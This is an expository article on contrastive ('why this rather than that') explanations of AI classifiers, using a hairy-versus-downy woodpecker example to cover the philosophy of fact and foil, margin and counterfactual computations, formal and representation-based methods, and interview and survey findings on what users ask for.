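# Contrastive explanations of AI classifiers: why people want them for borderline cases, and what they do for usefulness and understanding

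## What a contrastive explanation is, and what makes a case borderline

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". For a classifier, a computer program that sorts inputs such as photographs, loan applications or medical scans into categories, it explains why the program put an input in one category rather than another. The idea comes from philosophy and psychology. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, took it up in the late 2010s. Contrastive explanations seem best suited to borderline cases, where two categories fit almost equally well, but experiments are needed to show whether they help most there.

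Suppose a birdwatcher uploads a photograph of what she thinks is a downy woodpecker, and an identification app labels it "hairy woodpecker". The two species are easy to confuse. eBird, an online database of bird sightings, describes their plumage as "nearly identical". All About Birds, a teaching site of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, recommends looking at the bill, which is about as long as the head in a hairy woodpecker and shorter than the head in a downy. The hairy is also usually larger, but size helps little when a photograph shows one bird and nothing to compare it with.

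The app's classifier has a fixed list of labels, called classes. For every photograph, it computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A class's score is roughly higher the more the photograph resembles the examples of that class the classifier learned from. If the photograph were edited so that the bill shrank a little at a time, the hairy score would fall and the downy score would rise until the two crossed and the label changed. The class boundary, also called the decision boundary, is the set of inputs at which the highest-scoring class changes. The margin is the gap between the score of the top class and the score of the class it is compared with. It is wide for a photograph the classifier firmly labels a hairy woodpecker, and it falls to zero at the boundary.

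### Fact and foil

The birdwatcher wants to know why the app returned "hairy" rather than "downy". Philosophers call the chosen class the "fact" and the class she compares it with the "foil". The app could give her a one-sided explanation, which supports the chosen class without comparing it with another. It might cite the bird's black-and-white plumage, the red spot on the back of its head, and a bill about as long as its head. The bird may have all three features, and all three may have raised the score for "hairy", but male downies also have the plumage and the red spot, so only the bill helps answer her question.

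The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, develops the rule behind this, usually called the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to happen. In Lipton's example, two patients, Smith and Jones, differ in that only Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill, as long as Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it does not explain the contrast. Changing the foil can therefore change the explanation. If the birdwatcher had asked why the app did not return "crow", the plumage would have been a good answer.

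David Lewis, another philosopher, proposed a looser test, under which an explanation leaves out anything that would also have been part of the history of the alternative. Asked why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington for a trip in 1979, Lewis cites an invitation from Monash University. He also went because he likes good friends and plenty of trains, but the test excludes that reason because it would equally have led him to choose the other places. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, when it would not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford.

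The objection has some force for close calls. Suppose the photograph shows a long bill, which favours "hairy", and barred tail feathers, which favour "downy". By Lewis's test, the bill explains the label "hairy", and the explanation can leave out the tail. Lipton's test requires checking whether the downy side has something to match the bill, and arguably it does, because the barred tail feathers are equally strong evidence for "downy". One question Lipton lists as still open for his account is what an explanation needs when several differences work against each other. A small margin often reflects such a conflict, though it can also mean that the photograph is too blurred to give much evidence either way, in which case there may be no difference worth citing. The theory is therefore least developed for borderline cases, where contrastive explanations look most attractive.

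### Why people are thought to want contrast

According to the psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People explain the difference between the two cases by a factor the cases don't share, and treat what they do share as background. Hilton's example is the atomic bomb. If the question is why the United States dropped it on Japan rather than winning the war by conventional means, the answer is the number of lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was necessary for the bombing, but it doesn't explain why the United States chose the bomb over conventional means, because both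 options presuppose the war.

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) brought this claim into AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Part of his argument is that people tend to ask about things they find abnormal or unexpected, and the foil is what they expected instead. If the birdwatcher had also thought the bird was a hairy woodpecker, she would not have asked about the label.

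A difference is also easier to give, and to follow, than a full account of causes. Miller illustrates this with a program that labels pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled an animal a beetle rather than a spider, it can answer that the animal has six legs. Having six legs does not make an animal a beetle, and a full account of the label would have to cover wings, eyes and stingers, but the questioner needs none of that. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) conclude in *Explainable AI* that an explainer can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event.

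Lipton also argues that a "why" question without a foil is too broad. Someone who asks only "why hairy?" is asking how things would have been different if the app had not returned "hairy", which could have happened in far too many ways, such as with another species, another angle, or a squirrel on the feeder. Naming a foil reduces these possibilities and holds fixed everything the two cases have in common. Lipton's example is a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's running at all, so a complete list of them is a poor guide to repairing it. It is more useful for the owner to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

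Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't think all why-questions are contrastive. In their view, people sometimes ask why only to learn how a fact fits into the world, typically out of curiosity, and a good answer then follows the causal chain without a comparison. A birdwatcher with no idea what she has photographed may be asking a question of this kind. Other philosophers say that explaining a contrast requires at least partly explaining the fact on its own. In practice, people rarely state their foil when they ask why, so listeners have to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) found in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that listeners do this mostly from what could have happened instead.

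Most of this literature is about people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to software tentatively, writing that "one can argue" that contrastive explanations should come more naturally to lay users and be more valuable to them. The older work therefore gives a reason to expect that users of a classifier will want contrastive explanations, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

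A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the classifier would put in a different class. For the woodpecker, it might be the same photograph with a shorter bill, which the app would call "downy". Miller distinguishes this from contrast because a foil is another outcome, whereas a counterfactual is a case in which the cause was absent.

Usage in the AI literature is much looser. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that many researchers treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as closely related or interchangeable. It defines a contrastive explanation as a special kind of counterfactual, one that changes no feature unnecessarily. *ReasonX* (2026) searches for "minimal contrastive explanations" by minimising a distance to the other class, which most other writers would call looking for a counterfactual. But *Contrastive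 Concept Importance* (2026), a method for image classifiers, keeps to fact and foil. It explains the margin between them by dividing it among visual features that a person could recognise.

With two classes, the looseness matters little. If the app knows only hairy and downy woodpeckers, any change that stops it from answering "hairy" makes it answer "downy", so whatever had to change is a reasonable explanation of why it chose one and not the other. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the two kinds of explanation differ when there are many classes. In an app that covers several hundred species, the smallest change that rules out "hairy" may lead to a third bird that the birdwatcher never considered. Requiring the change to end at "downy" fixes most of this problem,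 but not all of it.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate logical formula for each class, so that any two classes can be compared. In its toy example, the formula for "pelican" requires only a pouch under the beak. The formula for "seagull" requires no pouch, small size, and either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in the example is large, with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing, so it counts as a pelican.

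The smallest change that would turn this pelican into a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it small, since it already has the white body and webbed feet. The shortest pair of reasons, one for each class, is that the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. This pair uses the grey wing because it is one condition, while the white body and webbed feet are two, but it requires one more change to the bird. The nearest seagull and the simplest account of what separates the classes are therefore different things, even when the foil stays the same. A user who mistakes the simplest account for the nearest seagull will wrongly think that this bird's wing kept it from being a seagull.

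### Three senses of "borderline"

A case is borderline for the model when the model's margin is small, regardless of what anyone thinks of the picture. It is borderline for the user when they are unsure or expected the other class, regardless of the margin. Sometimes the classes themselves overlap, meaning that the evidence in the picture fits both and no observer could decide between them from that evidence alone. These often occur together, which is presumably why people use one word for all three, but they don't have to.

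A case can be borderline for a model but not for a person who knows the subject. An experienced birder can identify a hairy woodpecker at a glance from a sharp side view against a snowdrift, with the bill in full profile. But if the app learned from photographs that include very few snowy backgrounds, its scores for hairy and downy woodpeckers may still be almost equal.

A user can be unsure about a case that is not borderline for the classifier. *Downy or Hairy?* (2024), a post on the birding blog Birds Outside My Window, discusses a photograph in which the bill seemed to be of intermediate length, perhaps because of the angle. The viewer was unsure, but the bird was not halfway between the two species, and a classifier with access to other marks, such as the white patch on the neck, could have given them very different scores. A beginner who has only ever heard of the downy is a more extreme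 case. She expects "downy" every time, so her expectation doesn't indicate how close the classifier's scores are.

The tail provides an example of real overlap. Downy woodpeckers usually have black bars on their outer tail feathers, while in most of the eastern United States the hairy's are completely white. But Project FeederWatch's *Tricky Bird ID* adds that hairy woodpeckers of the Pacific race and in Newfoundland can also have black bars. A photograph from the Pacific coast that shows little more than a barred tail therefore fits both species. A classifier trained on eastern birds may still return "downy" by a wide margin, and a visitor from Ohio may agree just as confidently, though the evidence doesn't justify that confidence. If the photograph also showed the bill, the overlap would disappear, because overlap depends on what the picture shows.

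The difference between the model's close calls and the user's matters when choosing a foil. Buçinca and colleagues observe that existing methods commonly use the model's closest alternative as the foil, and they doubt that this anticipates how people and models actually disagree. The app's runner-up could be a species that the birdwatcher ruled out at once, perhaps because of its habitat. An explanation that contrasts "hairy" with that species is contrastive in form but does not answer her question.

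### The argument about the boundary

Much of this subject rests on the intuition that people should want contrast most when a case is close to a class boundary, because the foil is then both obvious and plausible. The argument has five steps.

1. *Alignment.* When the margin is small, the user tends to be unsure as well, or to have expected the other class.
2. *Shared foil.* The alternative the user has in mind is the class on the other side of the nearby boundary.
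3. *Demand.* A user with such an alternative in mind wants to know "why not that one?", and wants it more than in clear-cut cases.
4. *Approval.* Such a user finds a contrastive explanation more useful than a one-sided one, and the advantage is larger than in clear-cut cases.
5. *Benefit.* The contrastive explanation also leaves the user with a better grasp of the classifier, or with better decisions, and here too the advantage is larger than in clear-cut cases.

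Hilton and Miller mainly support demand. Their appeal to surprise depends on what the user expected, so it applies to cases with a small margin only if alignment holds. Surprise might even be greater when the margin is wide. The birdwatcher would presumably be most surprised if the app put "hairy" far ahead of every other label for a bird she was certain was a downy.

The appeal to effort does give some separate support for linking contrastive explanations to borderline cases. On Lipton's view, as Miller quotes it, a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, "against which the differences stand out". Hairy and downy woodpeckers meet that requirement well. But too much similarity can weaken the argument. If the remaining differences are slight, or if some marks favor one species and some the other, an accurate contrastive explanation has to convey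 that the call was close, and that may satisfy the user less than a single decisive feature would.

People can like an explanation and learn nothing from it, so researchers measure approval and benefit separately. Perceived usefulness is how helpful people say an explanation is. Self-reported understanding is how well they say they understand the classifier. Measured understanding is how well they do on a test, which usually asks them to predict what the classifier will output for new cases. The birdwatcher might call the explanation about the bill very helpful and say she now knows how the app tells the two species apart, but still mispredict its next five labels because the app relies on the tail whenever the bill is out of view.

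She could become good at identifying woodpeckers without understanding the app, or learn to predict the app's errors without getting any better at identifying woodpeckers. How people feel can also differ from how they perform, as Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment on recommending exercises. Some participants saw a contrastive explanation before they decided, with a foil that the system had predicted for them. Others saw one only after committing to a choice, which then served as the foil. The first group reported feeling more competent, more autonomous and more closely related to the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their decisions or in what they learned about the task.

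## How contrastive explanations are computed, and what changes near the boundary

A classifier with three features is small enough to work through by hand, and it already behaves near its boundary in most of the ways that matter here. Suppose the woodpecker app measures bill length, x₁, and body size, x₂, each on a scale from 0 for the smallest value among its training photographs to 1 for the largest. A third feature, x₃, is 1 for a bird with black-and-white plumage and 0 for any other. With some invented weights, the two scores are:

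hairy = 7x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ − 6

downy = −3x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃ + 1

A long bill raises the hairy score and lowers the downy score, and a large body does the same less strongly. Black-and-white plumage adds 5 to both scores, so it cancels out of the margin between them:

margin = 10x₁ + 4x₂ − 7

The app labels both of the following birds "hairy", and both have black-and-white plumage.

| | Borderline bird | Clear bird |
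|---|---|---|
| Bill length, x₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Body size, x₂ | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Hairy score | 4.15 | 7.3 |
| Downy score | 3.95 | 2.7 |
| Margin | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Probability of "hairy" | 55% | 99% |
| Shortening of the bill that flips the label | just over 0.02 | just over 0.46 |
| Distance to the boundary | about 0.019 | about 0.43 |

The probabilities come from softmax, the function with which most classifiers turn scores into percentages. For two classes it reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).

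In the borderline bird, the plumage contributes 5 points to the hairy score, the bill 3.5 and the body size 1.65. A one-sided explanation that starts with the largest contribution would start with the plumage, which adds the same 5 points to the downy score. For the clear bird, it would start with the bill, which contributes 5.6. This order depends on the weights, and other weights could have put the plumage first for both birds. But whenever the two scores are close, a list of what supports one class leaves out nearly as much support for the other.

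The bill has a weight of 10 in the margin, so shortening it by 0.02 reduces a margin of 0.2 to zero. Body size has a weight of 4, so the classifier would also label the borderline bird a downy if its size fell by just over 0.05. The clear bird's size would have to fall by 1.15, which is more than the whole scale, so changing its size alone cannot change its label.

The shortest route to the boundary changes both features at once. The margin falls fastest when bill and body shrink in proportion to their weights, 10 and 4. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the margin by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights, which is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.77. Hence:

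distance to the boundary = margin ÷ length of the weight difference

For the two birds this gives 0.2/10.77 and 4.6/10.77, the distances in the table. These distances depend on the scales, so measuring bills in millimetres would change them but not the margins.

A neural network's boundary usually curves, so the formula is an approximation. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) apply it locally in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, dividing the margin between the two highest-scoring classes by how steeply that margin changes around the input.

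### What changes near the boundary

"It would have been a downy if the bill had been slightly shorter" is easy to follow, and only a borderline bird can be explained so briefly. But a change of 0.02 may be smaller than the error in measuring a bill from a photograph. If a slight turn of the bird's head shifts the measurement by 0.05, the explanation mainly shows that the call was close. A birdwatcher who takes it as a fact about woodpeckers will think that the species barely differ.

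Small changes can also flip an image classifier's label without producing anything a person would recognise as the other class. Gemou and colleagues therefore measured each input's distance to the boundary and its distance to real examples of the runner-up class. They then searched for a nearby change that would flip the label, using images, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries. Labels were easier to flip close to the boundary, but some flips ended in regions with few real examples of the new class. The two distances together predicted the outcome of the search better than the distance to the boundary alone. The search altered the network's internal representation, not the pictures, so even a flip that ended near many real examples was not yet something to show a user.

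The same experiments show that closeness to the boundary depends heavily on the particular model. On images of handwritten digits, two networks differed by about one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search found a flip. Retraining only the final layer from different random starting values also changed how often flips were possible, with little change in accuracy. Two equally accurate apps could therefore disagree about whether a given woodpecker is a borderline case.

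Retraining can invalidate counterfactuals for clear cases as well as borderline ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that the counterfactuals nearest to the original input, usually considered the best, often lie close to the boundary and are therefore particularly unstable. The clear bird's counterfactual, the same bird with a bill of 0.33, is only just a downy. If retraining moved the constant in the margin from −7 to −6.7, the app would call that counterfactual hairy. For a borderline case, retraining can also change the original label. If the constant moved to −7.3 instead, the clear bird would keep its label, but the app would call the borderline bird a downy, and the question "why hairy rather than downy?" would no longer apply.

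One remedy is to look for counterfactuals further inside the other class. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who saves the amount specified in the counterfactual, but the bank has since retrained its model and still rejects the application. The paper's method trains many plausible versions of the model and requires the counterfactual to reach a minimum average probability for the new class across them. Raising the minimum moves the counterfactual further from the boundary.

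A simpler version of this requirement is that the original model must give the altered woodpecker a 90% probability of being a downy. The clear bird's bill must then shrink by 0.68 instead of 0.46, about 1.5 times as much, and the borderline bird's by 0.24 instead of 0.02, twelve times as much. Making the explanation more robust therefore removes most of the brevity that made contrast attractive for the borderline bird.

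Feature attributions, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to the output, have a different weakness. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, compared them with counterfactuals on ten datasets. Where examples of different classes were mixed together, attributions from SHAP, a widely used method, tended to change more when the input changed slightly, and the nearest training example with a different label tended to be closer to the input. The researchers recommend counterfactuals for such cases, attributions where the classes are well separated, and no explanation where there is too little training data.

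The finding about attributions supports that advice better than the finding about counterfactuals does. The strongest correlations between uncertainty and distance to the counterfactual, from −0.45 to −0.89, used an uncertainty measure computed from the labels of the nearest training examples. A neighbour from another class both raises that measure and shortens the distance to a counterfactual, so part of the correlation comes from how uncertainty was measured. With a measure based on a random forest, a collection of decision trees, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. Zhu and colleagues also tested no users, and people don't necessarily find a closer counterfactual more useful.

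### Minimal sets of features

Some methods use logic to prove which features could have changed the class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, set out two kinds of explanation for a case v that a classifier κ puts in class c. A "why" explanation, or abductive explanation, is a set of features X that guarantees the class as long as those features keep their values:

for every input x: if x agrees with v on all features in X, then κ(x) = c

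A "why not" explanation, or contrastive explanation in the formal sense, is a set of features Y that could change the class while all the others stay fixed:

for some input x: x agrees with v on all features outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

Both sets must be minimal, in the sense that removing any feature would break the property.

For the clear woodpecker, the bill is the only "why" explanation and the only "why not" explanation. As long as the bill stays at 0.8, even the smallest possible body leaves a margin of 1, so the bill alone guarantees "hairy". It is also the only single feature that can flip the label. The borderline bird has two "why not" explanations, the bill and the body size, because changing either could flip the label. Its only "why" explanation contains both features, since fixing one leaves the other free to change the label. In this example, moving closer to the boundary makes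 the "why" explanation longer and increases the number of "why not" explanations.

The pattern follows from a general duality between the two kinds of explanation. Every "why" explanation includes at least one feature from each "why not" explanation, and removing any of its features would break this property. The reverse also holds. If a "why" set shared no feature with some "why not" set, someone could change the class by altering only features that the "why" set leaves free, so the "why" set would not guarantee the class. Programs use this duality to list explanations of one kind from those of the other.

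The definition doesn't depend on how far a feature has to move. The bill is a "why not" explanation for both birds, although one needs a change of 0.02 and the other 0.46. The birdwatcher couldn't tell from the set of features alone which bird was borderline, but the computation also finds new values that change the class, and a program can display them.

When there are several explanations, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, suggest either showing a smallest one or scoring each feature by the share of "why" explanations that contain it. This scoring would rate the borderline bird's bill and size as equally important, because its single "why" explanation contains both, even though the classifier gives the bill two and a half times as much weight as size.

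By default, the foil in these methods is "any other class", and Cuartas Granada and colleagues explicitly treat all alternatives as equivalent. A user can name a specific foil if the program replaces "a class other than c" with that class. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives an example where this matters. A classifier assigns disease type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. Changing blood pressure to normal would rule out type 2, but the classifier would then assign type 1. Getting to type 0 takes two changes, for instance normal blood pressure and a negative scan. The shorter answer would mislead a doctor who wanted to know why the diagnosis was not type 0.

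To handle several classes, Geibinger and colleagues' method returns a reason for each of the two classes being compared, plus a shared context that holds for both. In their example, "cannot fly" doesn't distinguish a cat from a dog, but it may be needed to distinguish both from a crow. In a woodpecker app that also covers crows, the plumage would go into the shared context, so the user would see it, but not as a reason for "hairy" over "downy". This seems better than dropping shared evidence, at least when other classes are also plausible.

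Proofs of this kind can take a lot of computation. A program can quickly find all the "why not" explanations for a decision tree. But decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, are harder, although they are often described as easy to interpret. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change could alter a decision list's output class is NP-complete, so hard instances are thought to take impractically long. Several of the problems Geibinger and colleagues define belong to a class believed to be harder still.

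Better algorithms help with models of moderate size. The method in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* solved 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, while the earlier method solved 166. For image classifiers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that people can recognise, but the computation needed to check an explanation still grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

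### Weight of evidence

A margin doesn't reveal whether the photograph itself favours one species or whether the app simply expects that species more often. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, separate the two with the weight of evidence, an older idea from information theory. It measures how much more probable the observed features are under one class than under another:

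weight of evidence = log [P(features | fact) / P(features | foil)]

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the final odds is the weight of evidence plus the logarithm of the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the features). If a fever doubles a patient's odds of having flu, for instance, its weight of evidence is log 2.

In the woodpecker example, the margin of 0.2 is the natural logarithm of the final odds, which are 55% to 45%, or about 1.22. Suppose the app's training photographs had three downies for every hairy, and its probabilities reflect that. The prior then contributes about −1.1, so the features must contribute 1.3, which means they are nearly four times as probable in a hairy as in a downy. The call is close only because hairies are rarer. If the training photographs had been evenly balanced, the features would contribute just 0.2, and the photograph would contain hardly any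 evidence either way. The birdwatcher would presumably want to know which of these two situations she was in, but she couldn't work it out from the margin or from the smallest change that would flip the classification.

The total also breaks down into a weight for each feature. The order of the features can matter, because each weight takes the earlier features into account. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention a rule of thumb for keeping explanations short, which is to show only features whose weight is above 2 or below −2. Under this rule, an explanation of a close call would show all the strong features if they pull in opposite directions, but might show none if the close call came from a blurred photograph.

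When there are many classes, the method rules them out in groups, step by step. A medical system might first explain why it favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favours flu over the other viral diseases. The foil at each step is a whole group, taken either from a classification the designer supplies or from an algorithm that searches for the split with the most evidence, while penalising very uneven splits. Halving the classes each time would take about nine steps for 500 bird species. Because the algorithm selects for strong evidence, species that resemble the predicted one will probably remain until the last steps. A birdwatcher who only wants to know about the downy woodpecker may have to read about owls and ducks first, and if several similar woodpeckers remain at the end, each of the final steps will offer only weak evidence.

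Many classifiers don't compute how probable the features are within each class. A second model then has to estimate these probabilities from the classifier's outputs, and the explanation is only as good as that estimate.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also tried the method on ten machine-learning practitioners, who used it to examine a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial. Seven accurately explained why the model had ruled out certain categories, which required using the stepwise explanations. Two gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values. The study had no comparison group using another kind of explanation, so it shows that most of these practitioners could use the method, but not whether it worked better than a one-sided explanation.

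### The direction that separates two classes

Neural networks usually turn an input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before scoring the classes. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) worked directly on that representation. The paper did much to bring contrastive explanations into research on text classifiers.

Their method starts from the network's final layer, which scores each class by multiplying the representation h by that class's weights w. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a single direction, u = w(fact) − w(foil), and the fact outscores the foil exactly when u·h is positive. The method then discards everything in the representation except its component along u:

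C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

The part of the representation perpendicular to u supports both classes equally, so removing it doesn't change how they compare. If the representation consisted of the three woodpecker features, u would be (10, 4, 0), ignoring the constants, and this step would remove the plumage.

To explain a decision, Jacovi and colleagues remove something from the input, such as a word, and measure the drop in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. In one test, a network judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. Networks trained on this task are known to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. The researchers found that this overlap strongly favoured "follows" over "neither" (an effect of 0.433 on a scale that runs to 1) but barely favoured it over "contradicts" (0.006). A one-sided explanation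 could show only that overlap mattered.

Another network predicted people's occupations from short biographies. When it predicted "paralegal", hiding names and pronouns lowered that answer's share by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but by only 0.02 against "composer". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The comparison therefore showed that the network used gender-related cues and which occupations it used them to separate.

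The person using the method can name the foil, and when the classifier makes an error, the correct answer is a natural choice. The method can also start from a feature and rank all possible foils by how much that feature separates them from the fact. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies the approach to models that predict the next word, where almost any word could be the foil. Removing words one at a time can become impractical with long texts and so many foils, so the paper adds faster methods that use gradients to estimate each word's influence.

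Measuring a feature's effect in probabilities makes the effect look larger near the boundary. Suppose removing a feature lowers the woodpecker margin by 1. The borderline bird's probability of being a hairy woodpecker falls from 55% to 31%, while the clear bird's falls from 99% to 97%. The same change in margin produces a measured effect about fourteen times as large for the borderline bird. This doesn't change how features rank within a single photograph, but an average over many photographs will mostly reflect the borderline ones.

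Comparing two classes at a time can also mislead when a third has a similar score. Suppose the app added the yellow-bellied sapsucker, another woodpecker, and gave it a score of 4.05 for the borderline bird regardless of bill length. The scores would then be 4.15 for "hairy", 4.05 for "sapsucker" and 3.95 for "downy". Shortening the bill by 0.02 would still bring the hairy and downy scores level, at 4.01, but the app would already have switched to "sapsucker". It wouldn't return "downy" until the bill was more than 0.033 shorter. The contrast between the two original species would still correctly describe what separates them, but it would no longer predict what the app will do.

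### Dividing the margin among visual features

*Contrastive Concept Importance* divides the margin directly, which avoids the distortion that comes with probabilities. The method looks for ten recurring patterns, or concepts, in a network's internal responses to images of the predicted class. It then starts from a baseline with every concept absent, gradually raises them all to their levels in the image being explained, and adds up how much each one moves the margin. A positive total supports the fact and a negative one supports the foil. The method can also split each total into an effect on each class's score.

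For a linear classifier, this means multiplying each feature's value by its weight. The borderline woodpecker's bill contributes 5 points to the margin, its body size 2.2 and its plumage nothing. Adding the constant of −7 leaves a margin of 0.2. Bill and size each contribute far more than that, so a chart of the contributions could make a close call look decisive unless it also showed the constant.

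The baseline also affects the explanation. If the comparison started from a bird with a bill and body size of 0.5, which lies exactly on the boundary, the bill would contribute nothing and the body size would account for the whole 0.2. Both answers are arithmetically correct. The answer is "mainly the bill" when this bird is compared with one whose values are both zero, and "only the size" when it is compared with the one on the boundary. The bird on the boundary seems the more natural comparison for someone asking about a close call, but the method as tested starts from zero.

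The paper compares beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confused. Several concepts that strongly supported "beagle" also supported "foxhound", so they partly cancelled out. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confused with beagles less often. Contrastive explanations seem to have fewer distinguishing concepts to draw on when two classes are similar. However, this finding is about the general similarity between classes, and even an easily confused pair will include some clear cases.

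To check that the concepts mattered to the network, the researchers removed the top two for each of 202 class pairs. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary one-sided ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil, as expected, because a one-sided ranking cannot mark them as evidence against the fact. The concepts only approximate the network's internal responses, and the researchers warn against relying on the exact scores.

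The user must choose one foil for each explanation, and a case with three close classes needs a separate explanation for each alternative. In the experiments, the concepts also came only from images of the predicted class, so they might not include a feature found mainly in the foil. For example, if the app learned its concepts from eastern hairy woodpeckers, the explanation could leave out the downy's barred tail.

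*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) explains a classification by comparing the image with a near miss, a very similar example from another class. To explain why a network called an image a teapot rather than a vase, the method finds the vase image whose internal representation is most similar to the teapot's. It ranks the concepts the network used for each image, drops those they share, and lists the rest as present in one and missing from the other. The designer chooses which class to compare against.

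A person might answer the same question with "it has a spout", but the computed explanations were much longer. Their median length was about 17 concepts even when they included only the most relevant ones, which made up the top quarter of the total relevance, and around 100 for the least relevant quarter. Removing what two similar images share does not by itself leave one or two differences that a person could name.

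## What people ask for: interviews, surveys and collected questions

If people want contrast most when two classes are close, they should ask for it when they have to tell similar things apart. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) included such a task in interviews about what people want from AI tools. The 32 participants were adults in the Vancouver area with no technical background in AI. In one of four imaginary situations, they were using a bird-recognition program to prepare for a biology exam that would require a short statement on how to tell different birds apart. The interviewers first asked an open question about what participants would want to know. They then asked them to choose and rank cards illustrating twelve kinds of information, such as similar examples, decision rules and accuracy figures.

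### Telling similar birds apart

Participants wanted the program to show how similar birds differ. One wanted it to "pinpoint unique features that made them really different from each other", and another wanted the differences laid out side by side. Participants also expected the program to tell similar birds apart and to indicate when an identification was uncertain.

This is good evidence that people want to know the differences when their task is to state them. But the exam required a comparison, so the answers don't show that people want one just because two classes are close. Someone who only wants to name the bird at her feeder might not care how it differs from the next most likely species.

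The cards drew mixed reactions. One of them, the "counterfactual example", showed two birds that the program labelled differently, with the differing features highlighted. One participant said the card made those features easier to remember, but also expected to "remember the wrong thing" because they were already confused and the card gave them more similar information. The similarity that makes people want a contrast can apparently also make the contrast confusing. Other participants couldn't see how this card differed from one showing feature attributions, since both highlighted parts of the bird. Jin and colleagues suggest offering counterfactual examples on request rather than showing them first.

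Some participants preferred a decision tree for telling easily confused birds apart, perhaps because its branches show the alternatives side by side. Others found even a tree with two features too complicated. So people who ask for contrast don't necessarily want a counterfactual, and they may disagree about which format gives them what they want.

In the situations about house prices and diabetes risk, participants liked counterfactual examples for a different reason. The cards suggested what they could change to raise the price or lower the risk. One participant would have chosen only this card when deciding on renovations. That participant wanted advice about the house rather than an explanation of how the program works. A birdwatcher has no use for advice on what to change, so the appeal of counterfactuals in these tasks is weak evidence that people want them from an identification app.

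Across all the situations, participants picked feature attributions 143 times out of 248. These explanations don't have to compare the output with any alternative. Jin and colleagues warn against choosing explanations by these counts. The situations were imaginary, the cards' content was made up, and a few participants seem to have picked a card because it mentioned a feature they cared about.

### Questions that name an alternative

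Some people ask contrastive questions without an exam to prompt them. In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey surveyed users' questions about context-aware systems, which adjust their behaviour to the user's situation. According to Jin and colleagues, a list of explanation types originated in this work, with separate entries for "why" and "why not" alongside inputs, outputs, certainty, "what if", "how to" and "when".

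A user who asks "why not?" names the foil explicitly, so the list is evidence that users sometimes want contrastive explanations. It doesn't show that they want them more when two outcomes are close, and closeness may hardly matter for systems of this kind. If a phone fails to silence itself in a meeting, its owner asks "why not?" because she expected it to, however close the software came to doing so.

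The most enthusiastic answers come from a survey of 33 volunteers, including professors, researchers and students, in *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers explained each of a classifier's outputs by showing the training images that had influenced it most. "Support" images came from the predicted class and favoured the prediction. "Support by contrast" images also favoured it, but they came from the other class and showed what that class looks like. Two further groups counted against the prediction. After demonstrating the explanations, the researchers asked whether the use of contrast had "enhanced your understanding". They report that all the participants agreed, although their table of individual answers includes one neutral reply.

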